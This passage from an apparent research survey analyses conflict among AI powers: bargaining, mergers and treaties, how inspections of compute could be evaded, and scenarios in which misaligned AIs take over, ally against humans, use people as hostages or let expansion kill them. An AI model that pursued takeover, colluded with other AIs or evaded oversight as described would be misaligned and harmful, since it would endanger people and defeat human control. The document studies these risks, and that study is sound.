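Trade could keep misaligned AIs from fighting each other too, as long as each has resources or skills the other lacks. Two AIs that could each make everything they needed would lose less if fighting ended their trade.

Legal rights could also make an AI strong enough to stop needing its partners. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Privacy would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength, and so harder to agree on a settlement.

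### When robots do the fighting

The main counterargument is that robot armies reduce what leaders lose by starting a war. A leader who sends machines to fight does not have to explain soldiers' deaths to their families. If this halves the losses from war, from a fifth of the prize to a tenth, no settlement will satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 111 percent, rather than 125 percent. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) adds that AI could hide who launched an attack and so reduce the attacker's risk of punishment. Military AI that is powerful but vulnerable could also tempt its owner to use it before an enemy destroys it.

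*TASRA* reports a more hopeful idea, in which nations let drones fight each other, killing no one, to find out who would win a real war. But the losing side would have to accept the result while its population, and perhaps its nuclear weapons, remained intact. It could settle if it trusted the drone battle as a forecast, but it might keep fighting if it thought it could still win a war against people and cities.

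Robots probably do less to encourage war between nuclear powers, whose leaders fear losing their cities more than losing their soldiers. Fearon also expects AI to favor defense in conventional fighting, because attackers must expose themselves as they cross ground. He thinks early users of AI on the battlefield might still seize marginal territory, and compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Mueller similarly expects great-power wars to remain the easiest to deter because the losses would be so obvious. Smaller attacks look safer and are easier to conceal, but any of them could grow into a larger war.

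## Conquest, merger and treaty as routes from several powers to one

A world that starts with several AI powers may end up as a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. That agency could be a dictator, an AI, a democratic world government or a treaty body, and it can leave most decisions to others. For example, if two hundred states kept their own laws and taxes, but one inspectorate could stop any of them from arming against it, that arrangement would come close to being a singleton.

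### Why several powers might not last

Bostrom points to a long trend from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organizations. The recent record is less clear, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

A stronger argument for expecting a single power eventually is that the change from several powers to one may be irreversible. If several powers have a 1 percent chance per decade of becoming one, and a single power never breaks up, the chance that they will have become one within a thousand years is about 63 percent.

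Past empires broke up because rulers died, successors had other aims, and officials grew disloyal. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove these causes. An institution could store its founding goals digitally, with many copies to correct errors, and have AI systems apply them to new cases. If one of those systems drifted from those goals, the institution could restart it from an earlier copy. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

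The calculation also assumes the 1 percent chance stays the same. If it halves every decade, because defenses improve as technology matures, the total chance never rises above about 2 percent. A multipolar world that survived its first few decades might last indefinitely. So the case for eventual consolidation depends on whether conquest, merger or treaty stays possible after the transition.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, gives an economic reason to expect fewer and larger powers. Large organizations can spread fixed costs over more output, but their members have conflicting interests. Managers protect their departments and workers hide mistakes, so the organization pays for audits and incentives to limit the damage. These costs grow faster than the workforce, so companies eventually stop growing. If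 every worker were an AI loyal to the same person, most of these costs would disappear.

Suppose each doubling in size cuts a company's production costs by 5 percent, but internal conflict adds 7 percent. The company does better to stay small. If AI workers reduce the added cost of conflict to 1 percent, each doubling saves about 4 percent, and a company a thousand times larger can produce for about a third less. Dai suggests that a country might put all its productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

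The argument is convincing about conflicts of interest, but other limits on size remain. Information still takes time to travel, and a central planner with loyal workers can still misjudge what people want. If the workers are copies of one system, they may all make the same mistake. The argument also holds only if the AI systems are loyal. Lower costs also do not give a country control over its neighbors.

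### Conquest and outgrowing

Conquest requires a decisive strategic advantage. Successful conquests have often failed later because the winner could not find enough loyal soldiers and officials to hold what it had taken. An AI power could copy its administrators and police, which would make occupation easier but would not protect its own cities from nuclear retaliation during the war.

A power might also outgrow its rivals without attacking them. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. But AI could make growth accelerate, because a larger economy can run more AI researchers, who then speed up growth. For example, an economy of size 1 might have a rival of size 1.2, with each growing at a yearly rate proportional to its current size, starting at 100 percent for the smaller and 120 percent for the larger. After about ten months, the smaller economy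 would have reached 5 and the larger one 30. The larger power's lead would have grown from 20 to 500 percent, and its share of the total from 55 to 86 percent.

The result depends on each economy improving separately. If ideas spread quickly or the two economies trade freely, the smaller one benefits from the larger one's progress. Growth also needs land, energy and materials, and a power that runs out of its own must buy them, seize them, or find unclaimed ones, such as those in space.

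A power with 86 percent of world output is still not a singleton if its rival can destroy its cities. A power that outgrows its rival will own most of the new wealth long before it can give the rival orders. The smaller power may also attack before the gap widens.

### Merging two sets of goals

Two AIs could avoid a war by building a successor that pursues both their goals and handing it everything they control. In the earlier example of A and B, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and it destroys the remaining 0.20. If they split that 0.20 equally instead, A gets 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58 and B gets 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42.

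The economist John Harsanyi proved a result in 1955 that suggests what the successor's goal should look like. Assume that A, B and the successor all choose consistently between gambles, that they agree on the probabilities, and that the successor is indifferent between two options whenever both A and B are. The successor must then maximize a weighted sum of A's and B's goals:

*w*<sub>A</sub> × (value to A) + *w*<sub>B</sub> × (value to B)

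Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so A and B have to bargain over them. Even weights that seem natural, such as 0.58 and 0.42, can leave B worse off than war would. If each side values every additional unit of the prize equally, a unit given to A adds 0.58 to the weighted sum and a unit given to B adds only 0.42. The successor therefore gives A the whole prize and B nothing, whereas B could expect 0.32 from war.

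The weights produce the intended split if each side values additional units less as it gets more. For example, if the value of a share is its logarithm, the successor gives A 0.58 and B 0.42. Two AIs that value each additional unit as much as the last could instead write the division into the successor's program, or draw lots, with a 58 percent chance that the successor adopts A's goal alone.

Harsanyi's result also fails when the two sides disagree about probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the best deal, as both sides judge it beforehand, then lets the weights change. After each observation, the successor multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given to that observation, so weight shifts toward whichever side predicts better.

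Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new mine contains rich ore, and B thinks there is a 90 percent chance. If the ore is there, A's weight becomes 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29 and B's becomes 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.378. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the weights are 0.43 and 0.57. If the ore is missing, A's rescaled weight rises to 0.87 and B's falls to 0.13. Using its own probabilities, A expects an average weight of 0.65 and B expects 0.52. Both sign because each expects more than its starting weight, which was 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B.

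In effect, the two sides have bet on whose predictions will be more accurate. Over many observations, a side that predicts badly could lose nearly all its weight, so a merger could end much like a conquest for the weaker forecaster. That side could insist on fixed weights, but then both sides would be giving up a bet that each expects to win.

Each side must also verify that the successor has the agreed goals, and neither wants to hand over its weapons first. They could transfer control in a hundred small steps, so that a side that cheated at any one step would gain little. But even a small step may matter if it tips the military balance.

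Governments can't combine their goals this precisely, although several could build one AI and agree on whose instructions it follows. A merger also doesn't guarantee peace for the powers outside it. In the earlier example with three equal powers, the third could try to bribe one of the two allies to change sides, but it would lose that option if the allies merged.

### What a treaty would have to verify

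A treaty could leave the powers separate and give a common body authority over only the most dangerous activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current applications that are safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence.

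Tracking chips, as Brundage proposes, is easiest at large sites. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs more than 100 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would look much more like ordinary industry, although a large training run would be slower across them than at a single site.

Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just by knowing where they are. Developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' requests. Inspectors would therefore need records of the programs that ran, and a way to check that the owner had not falsified them. Better training methods are even harder to control, because a researcher can memorize one and take it abroad.

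Going by Gan's model of competing laboratories, a treaty might have to limit capability research very strictly to slow takeoff much, and a limit that strict would make even small violations valuable. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving the share that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, stretches takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. The pace that is best for the laboratories jointly stretches takeoff to 69 months, but it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. A laboratory that secretly used 1 percent would have about 17 times the permitted amount. It would initially advance about four times as fast as a rival that complied, because quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress in the model.

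*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It is hard to prove what a secret project was for, and inspectors could hardly wait for proof that an AI had this capability. The draft therefore presumes that any development that exceeds its limits without authorization from its international body aims at superintelligence. This gives the signatories a clearer threshold for action than deterrence by sabotage does, but a government that broke a limit by accident or for commercial reasons would face the same presumption.

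The value of inspections also depends on the speed of AI progress. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72 percent chance of finding one that takes a year, but only a 27 percent chance if it takes three months. Governments also need time to respond after a violation is found, and during a fast takeoff, a delay of more than a year would let the violator finish. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed a large biological weapons program that violated a 1972 treaty, but American and British inspectors did not visit the sites until January 1991.

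### Who would enforce it

Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) considers how the prospect of very rapid AI progress changes states' incentives to make and keep arms control agreements. Cheating becomes more tempting because a secret lead could be decisive. States also have more reason to sign, because each fears both an accident and defeat by a rival. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether states can detect cheating in time.

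Changes in power after signing can undo a treaty even if nobody cheats. Suppose A and B agree to the 58–42 split, and A's chance of winning a war later rises from 60 to 90 percent. War is then worth 0.72 to A, more than the 0.58 it gets under the treaty. To keep A in the treaty, the other signatories would have to threaten to help B enough to bring A's chance of winning below 73 percent. Or the treaty could let the shares change with power, although B might then regret having signed.

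The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. Japan came to see the ratio as an insult and a constraint, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. No other signatory was willing to use force to keep Japan in the treaty.

Nuclear agreements have the same weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers each have a veto. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty that the Security Council enforced could restrain small states but not the United States or China, the states that matter most.

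A treaty enforcer strong enough to restrain any signatory would be close to a singleton, and the signatories would need to trust whoever controlled it. They might build an AI to enforce the treaty, as in one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, but they would have to verify its goals as carefully as if they were merging. If the enforcer is weak, the treaty may last only as long as all the signatories want it.

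### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how far existing commitments are from such a treaty. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI rather than specifically to superintelligence.

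According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

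The companies also agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards. As webindia123 reports, the signatories accept that lawmakers may eventually make the four layers compulsory, but the accord creates no legal duty now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms in part as "police yourselves".

The original accord included no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

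The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety work. But if all three laboratories in the model raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also race faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

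Voluntary restraint by one laboratory does not substitute for a common rule either. In the model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the jointly best pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent. These figures depend on the model's illustrative assumptions. Regardless of those assumptions, the accord binds no foreign company or government and gives nobody authority to inspect a rival's chips or stop a training run.

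### What each route costs and whom it excludes

| Route | Main cost | Can the parties undo it? | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest by force | Destruction, and the risk of losing | Only if the losers can rearm | The defeated |
| Outgrowing rivals | Little, unless a rival attacks in time | Yes, while rivals can still catch up | Powers that grow too slowly |
| Merger | Opening each side's systems to the other | Hardly, once the successor controls everything | Anyone outside the bargain |
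| Treaty | Inspections and slower progress | Yes, unless the enforcer can prevent withdrawal | States that the main powers can ignore |

A merger looks best if the only goal is to avoid destruction, since A and B keep the 0.20 they would lose in a war. But each one's share depends on what it could get by fighting. A country that could neither harm nor help them would have no bargaining power, and the successor would care about its people only if A or B already did. A treaty can include weaker states more easily, because inspectors need access to those states' territory and the states can ask for something in return.

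Members who can leave a treaty can escape terms the founders chose badly, but they can also leave to rearm. A treaty could let members correct bad terms by expiring after a fixed period unless they renewed it, and by keeping enough of them independently armed to resist the enforcer, but those members could still fight each other. Making war impossible would mean giving up those arms, and with them the means to correct a mistake in the treaty.

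## What would happen to humans who are not combatants

Most people caught in a war among AI powers would have no part in starting or fighting it. They could lose their lives, their control over how they are governed, or their share of the land, energy and matter that civilization could use in the future. Any of these losses can happen without the others. The survivors of a nuclear war might still govern themselves, while two AIs that avoided war by dividing the world between them might let everyone live but give them no say in how the world was run.

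### Attacks on people

An AI power has a military reason to attack civilians if its enemy depends on their work. It could weaken the enemy by killing the electricians who maintain its data centers and the engineers who run its factories, or by driving them from their homes. As robots took over this work, attacking the workers would no longer have this military benefit, but a conqueror would also lose one reason to spare them, because it would not need their labor.

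Automated defenses could also kill people without anyone planning it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which states let AI command tens of millions of drones and program in "red lines" that trigger a counterattack. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough, and each counterattack crosses another red line. Leaders don't back down because they would look weak to voters, so the machines keep fighting even as the people they defend die. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a slower war, in which each side reluctantly builds more robots to target the other's citizens until nobody is left. Critch notes that a slow war gives outsiders more chances to make peace, so a fast one might be more likely to end in extinction.

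Even nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a small team's search for ways AI could kill everyone. The team concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads are too few to hit a population so widely spread or to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

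These findings are about extinction, but a war could kill most people without causing it. If 90 percent of humanity died, about 800 million people would still be alive. Vermeer argues that extinction by any of these means would require an AI that set out to cause it and kept going after society collapsed. A power that only wanted to defeat its rival would have little reason to hunt down people in remote villages afterward, so these weapons are much more likely to cause mass death than extinction. But the team did not study what a huge robot industry might do to the environment by accident.

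### Food, power and medicine

An attack on machines can also kill people. A data center that directs an army's drones may also schedule food deliveries and store hospital records. A power failure stops water pumps, refrigerators and dialysis machines, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

If essential services failed, the number of deaths would depend mainly on how long they were down and whether help arrived. After a hurricane, repair crews and food come from places the storm missed. A war that damaged every major economy might leave nobody able to send help, and neutral countries that import their food or medicine would suffer too. Automation would add to the danger if few people still knew how to run a farm or a power grid without AI. These failures would mainly threaten lives, though people could keep control of their governments if enough of the state survived.

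### Hostages

If only one side cares about people, the other can use them as hostages. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and splitting the savings from peace equally gives A 0.58. If B would kill many people in a war, and A would give up 0.20 of the prize to save them, war is worth only 0.28 to A. Splitting the savings equally then gives A 0.48, so B gains a tenth of the prize.

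The threat makes a peaceful settlement easier to find because it doubles the bargaining range from 0.20 to 0.40. It also gives B a reason to keep its hostages alive. But B might destroy one city to prove that it would destroy another. A could try to discourage such threats by refusing to make concessions, but this protects people only if B learns of the refusal beforehand and believes it. Even if nobody dies, the side that cares about people ends up with fewer resources to help them.

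In a scenario imagined by Critch and Tsimerman, a robotics company at war with governments secretly develops lethal pathogens and a vaccine. It releases the pathogens, intending to trade the vaccine for its own safety, but no deal follows and most people die. A contagious disease is a poor bargaining tool because it keeps spreading while the two sides negotiate.

### The price of sparing people

An AI that cared very little about people might still spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in the institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, less than half a billionth. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of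 its energy. The bodies of 8 billion people, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates that keeping people alive would also delay an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. The AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. But the ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources are grim. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software.

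Yudkowsky replies that an AI has no reason to leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth intercepts a tiny fraction of the sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares adds that even an indifferent AI would have reasons to kill people. It could burn living things for energy, and killing humans would remove the risk that they might build a rival superintelligence.

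Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that these gains are so small that even a slight wish to keep people alive would outweigh them. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an AI would have such a wish. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little itself or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would offer it something in return. A commenter replying to Greenblatt put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Nobody has a way to test either estimate on a superintelligence.

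### Why a war raises the price

In a war, an AI can lose far more by making the same concession. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry. If one stops expanding for a month to protect farmland, its rival grows to twice its size, and its own chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 percent. Even a three-day delay lowers it to about 48.3 percent. That loss of 1.7 percentage points is millions of times larger than the billionth that an AI with no rival would lose by delaying a month.

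If both AIs stopped for a month, their chances would stay equal and each would lose almost nothing. They could agree to leave the farmland alone, but each would need to know the other was keeping the agreement. Otherwise, both might build over it even if both would have preferred to feed people.

For this reason, Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. Soares replied that long fights over resources are unlikely, because one AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. A short war would limit the damage from a rush to build factories, but people's survival would then depend entirely on whether the winner wanted them alive.

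Factories built to prepare for war could ruin the environment before any fighting began. In one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, three automated organizations divide the Earth and the space above it into separate sectors to avoid a conflict. Their agreement doesn't limit preparations for war, and each organization expands and fortifies its sector as fast as it can in case the others attack later. They never fight, but the people in the sectors lose control of the Earth and then die because the factories use up their farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

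### Estimates of deaths

Greenblatt estimates in his notes that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die in expectation, and there is a 25 percent chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. The rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that actively want people dead. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent. Christiano instead estimated the probability that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, which he put at roughly 50 percent.

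Both estimates are conditional on an AI takeover, not on a war between AIs. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, so people lose control in every case Greenblatt's estimate covers, even those in which everyone survives. The estimate does not apply to a war between states that keep control of their AI, where deaths would depend mostly on the weapons used and the damage to supplies.

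A war between misaligned AIs would probably raise the estimate. Greenblatt writes that a small wish to keep people alive would not be enough in some cases, including an uncoordinated industrial race among several AIs. He also writes that with many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one would benefit from mass death, for example through a pandemic. In the notes, the chance that an AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive is 30 percent. If a war made weaker motives useless, the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people could rise from 25 to around 70 percent. Even a thousandth would not cover the three-day delay in the example. The 70 percent figure is close to a worst case, since it assumes that the war continues throughout the expansion and that the AIs never agree to protect the environment.

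### Would AIs protect people from one another?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that well-meaning AIs would restrain the others. A more ambitious idea is to use misaligned AIs against each other. If an AI's goals conflict with humanity's, they probably conflict with other AIs' goals too, so people might reward each AI for exposing the others' plots. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this idea but argues that the AIs would ally against humans instead.

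In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting people's, just as nobody refuses to do business with a farmer for taking eggs from hens. The AIs might inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or together build a third AI that both trusted. People could not safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares also say it is hard to predict whether there would be several comparable AIs at all.

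But AIs that cooperated this well would also have little need to rush, so sparing people would again take less than a billionth of their resources. If just one of them wanted people to live, it could compensate the others. An AI with 1 percent of all resources could give up a billionth ten million times over. If the others knew how much it cared, they might demand much more than they would lose, which is the hostage problem again. Still, the possibility of compensation is an advantage over a world with one indifferent AI, where nobody could offer it.

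Several AIs are therefore most dangerous to human lives if they cannot keep agreements with each other. If they can, people are more likely to survive but may still lose control of the future and nearly all of its resources. How bad that would be depends partly on one's values. Soares cares more about what becomes of the universe than about whether a few people survive in something like an alien zoo. Another commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

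### Humans as allies

People would be most useful as allies early in a conflict, while they still ran the power stations, ports and armies. Greenblatt notes that an AI might kill fewer people during this period to keep human allies. An alliance could also give people some influence over a settlement, because each side would risk having them join the other.

That influence might not last. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, two AIs seize the internet and a minority of humanity sides with them. The alliance wins a global war, and the AIs make the survivors' lives pleasant while privately building an economy that needs no human workers. They then use the survivors as raw material. The trade Salib and Goldstein propose would have the same weakness if human work became worth less than the resources needed to keep people alive. Yudkowsky compares this to what happened to horses once there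 were cars.

Human powers have abandoned their allies in similar ways. In 1783, Britain ended its war with the United States by ceding land where its Native American allies lived, and it gave them no part in the negotiations. To avoid this, human allies of an AI would need something that kept its value after the war, such as usable weapons.

Legal rights might not be enough to protect humans. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require humans to obey the mice, and they predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power. The comparison fits an AI that does not care about people but is weaker for one that does, since parents look after infants who could never force them to.

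## Calculations about conflict over space

An AI power that captured just a millionth of the sun's output would have about 2,000 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nobody has built the machines this would take, but their physics is understood well enough to estimate how valuable a lead in space would be and how hard it would be to defend.

### The race for the sun's energy

Most proposals for capturing the sun's output involve a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors in orbit around it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly automated factories could build one out of the planet Mercury. The factories start with one square kilometer of solar panels and use a tenth of their energy to launch material into space. They turn half of the planet into collectors, which beam power back to speed up the digging. Even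 if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the factories dismantle Mercury in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

Because the growth is exponential, a small head start can lead to a large share of the energy. Suppose two rivals each double their collectors every month, and one starts three months earlier. The leader always has eight times as many collectors as its rival, so when the collectors have surrounded the sun, the leader gets 89 percent of the energy. If collectors double only once a year, the same head start gives the leader 54 percent.

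Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, estimates in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a rival who started four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. If the leader had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. The leader could also build closer to the sun and shade its rival's solar collectors. One reader objected that no power with this technology would wait years to use it, because all of them would already be racing to grow on Earth. Stone replied that a weaker power might still overtake the others by putting all its resources into space expansion while they spent theirs on Earth.

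Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. But even if each country claimed space resources only in proportion to its output, a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that briefly had 90 percent of world output because of better technology would lose that lead once others caught up, unless it had already claimed 90 percent of the sun's energy.

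For now, anyone competing for space has to launch from Earth. A podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) suggests that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and raises the question of whether the country could use this to keep rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, firing lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. A war over the solar system could therefore begin on Earth, long before anyone had built much in space, while rivals could still stop the leader.

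### The race to other stars

A lead no longer multiplies in travel between stars. If two rivals launch probes a year apart at nearly the speed of light, the leader stays about one light-year ahead however far they go, and reaches every star only a year before the other.

A faster probe can erase that lead. If the leader's probe travels at 80 percent of the speed of light and the follower's leaves a year later at 99 percent, the second probe overtakes the first after 4.2 light-years, just short of the nearest star.

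Entering the race takes surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Launchers in the solar system accelerate it, and it carries a rocket to slow down at the other end. These are their figures for sending probes to every galaxy within reach:

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Time to collect the energy |
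|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 metric tons | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 metric tons | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The launch times are based on a complete Dyson swarm that captures a third of the sun's output and launchers that waste half of the captured energy. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 metric tons instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the most vulnerable. If large dust particles were ten times as common, probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

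If these figures are roughly right, a dominant power would find it hard to keep others from leaving. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest it might send "police probes" everywhere first. Even a power with no use for other galaxies might claim them so that nobody could use them against it, and its rivals might reason the same way.

A power without rivals would have little reason to hurry. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. According to Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, we lose access to about 160 billion stars a year this way. But if about 10²¹ stars are within reach, the yearly loss is only one part in six billion. Over ten years of negotiation about how to divide space, less than two billionths of the total would be lost.

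### Attack and defense at a distance

One kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 megatons of TNT, about 200 times the Hiroshima bomb. It would take 20 years to travel ten light-years, but light from the launch would take only ten, so a defender who saw the launch would have ten years to prepare. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to 37 days, and a laser beam gives none because it travels as fast as the light from its launch. A defender who missed the launch and first saw the slower projectile when it was as far away as the sun is from Earth would have eight minutes.

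An attacker can predict a planet's orbit centuries ahead, and the planet can't move out of the way, but smaller targets can. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, argues that destroying something far away requires concentrating energy on a tiny spot, so a defender can escape by moving unpredictably. A space station that changes its speed by one meter per second will be more than 30,000 kilometers from its expected position a year later. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the station where it was a century ago, and its laser beam takes another century to arrive.

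The attacker could respond by hitting everything in the area. A one-gram pellet at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 kilotons of TNT. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, sending one through every square kilometer of a disc as wide as Earth's orbit would take about four hours of the sun's energy output. The pellets would devastate inhabited stations, but against a swarm of thin mirrors, many might only punch holes. If the defender spread out over a disc 100 times as wide, the same attack would take almost five years of the sun's output. Dispersal is a strong defense, but only if the defender has time to spread out before the attack.

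Stone has reached opposite conclusions about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Stone expected attackers to win because destructive technology has always been more powerful than defensive technology. The later essay on the three stages estimates that a defender with a Dyson swarm would need a fifth as much energy as an equally large attacker, or perhaps only a twentieth. A field of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. The defender could rebuild with nearby materials, while the attacker would have to wait a century to learn whether its strike had worked and would still have to occupy the system.

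The estimate of a fifth is a judgment, not a calculation. It assumes that the defender has a finished swarm and keeps constant watch, and that the attacker wants to take over the star's energy. Stone thinks attack has the advantage if the aim is to kill people, because radiation can cover a wide area. Attack also has the advantage, in Stone's view, if the settlers have just arrived and have no defenses.

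A year's head start helps settlers more if they can build quickly. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) models disputes over planets as battles in which each side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers and the quality of the enemy's weapons. A side's fighting strength is then proportional to the quality of its weapons times the square of its numbers, so a side with three times the forces can match an enemy whose weapons are nine times as effective. If the first settlers double their forces every month, after a year they have 4,096 times what they started with, and newcomers who arrive with that same starting force have almost no chance. If doubling takes five years, the first settlers have only 15 percent more than the newcomers. The model assumes that the sides meet and fight, so it doesn't cover bombardment from another star.

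Distance also makes promises hard to check. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that no interstellar defense can be perfect and that only a physical visit could verify another civilization's claims about itself. But it also argues that a civilization with no reason to fear retaliation has little need to destroy others. A power spread over many star systems might be in that position, because no single strike could disarm it.

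*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers settlers who stay on the move, in a ship traveling so close to the speed of light that its crew would see 10,000 years of human history in less than a year on the way to Earth. The ship could avoid attack by changing course unpredictably. But a harmless society could become a dangerous rival within months of the crew's time, which would give the crew a reason to hide or to strike first.

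### What a race would select for

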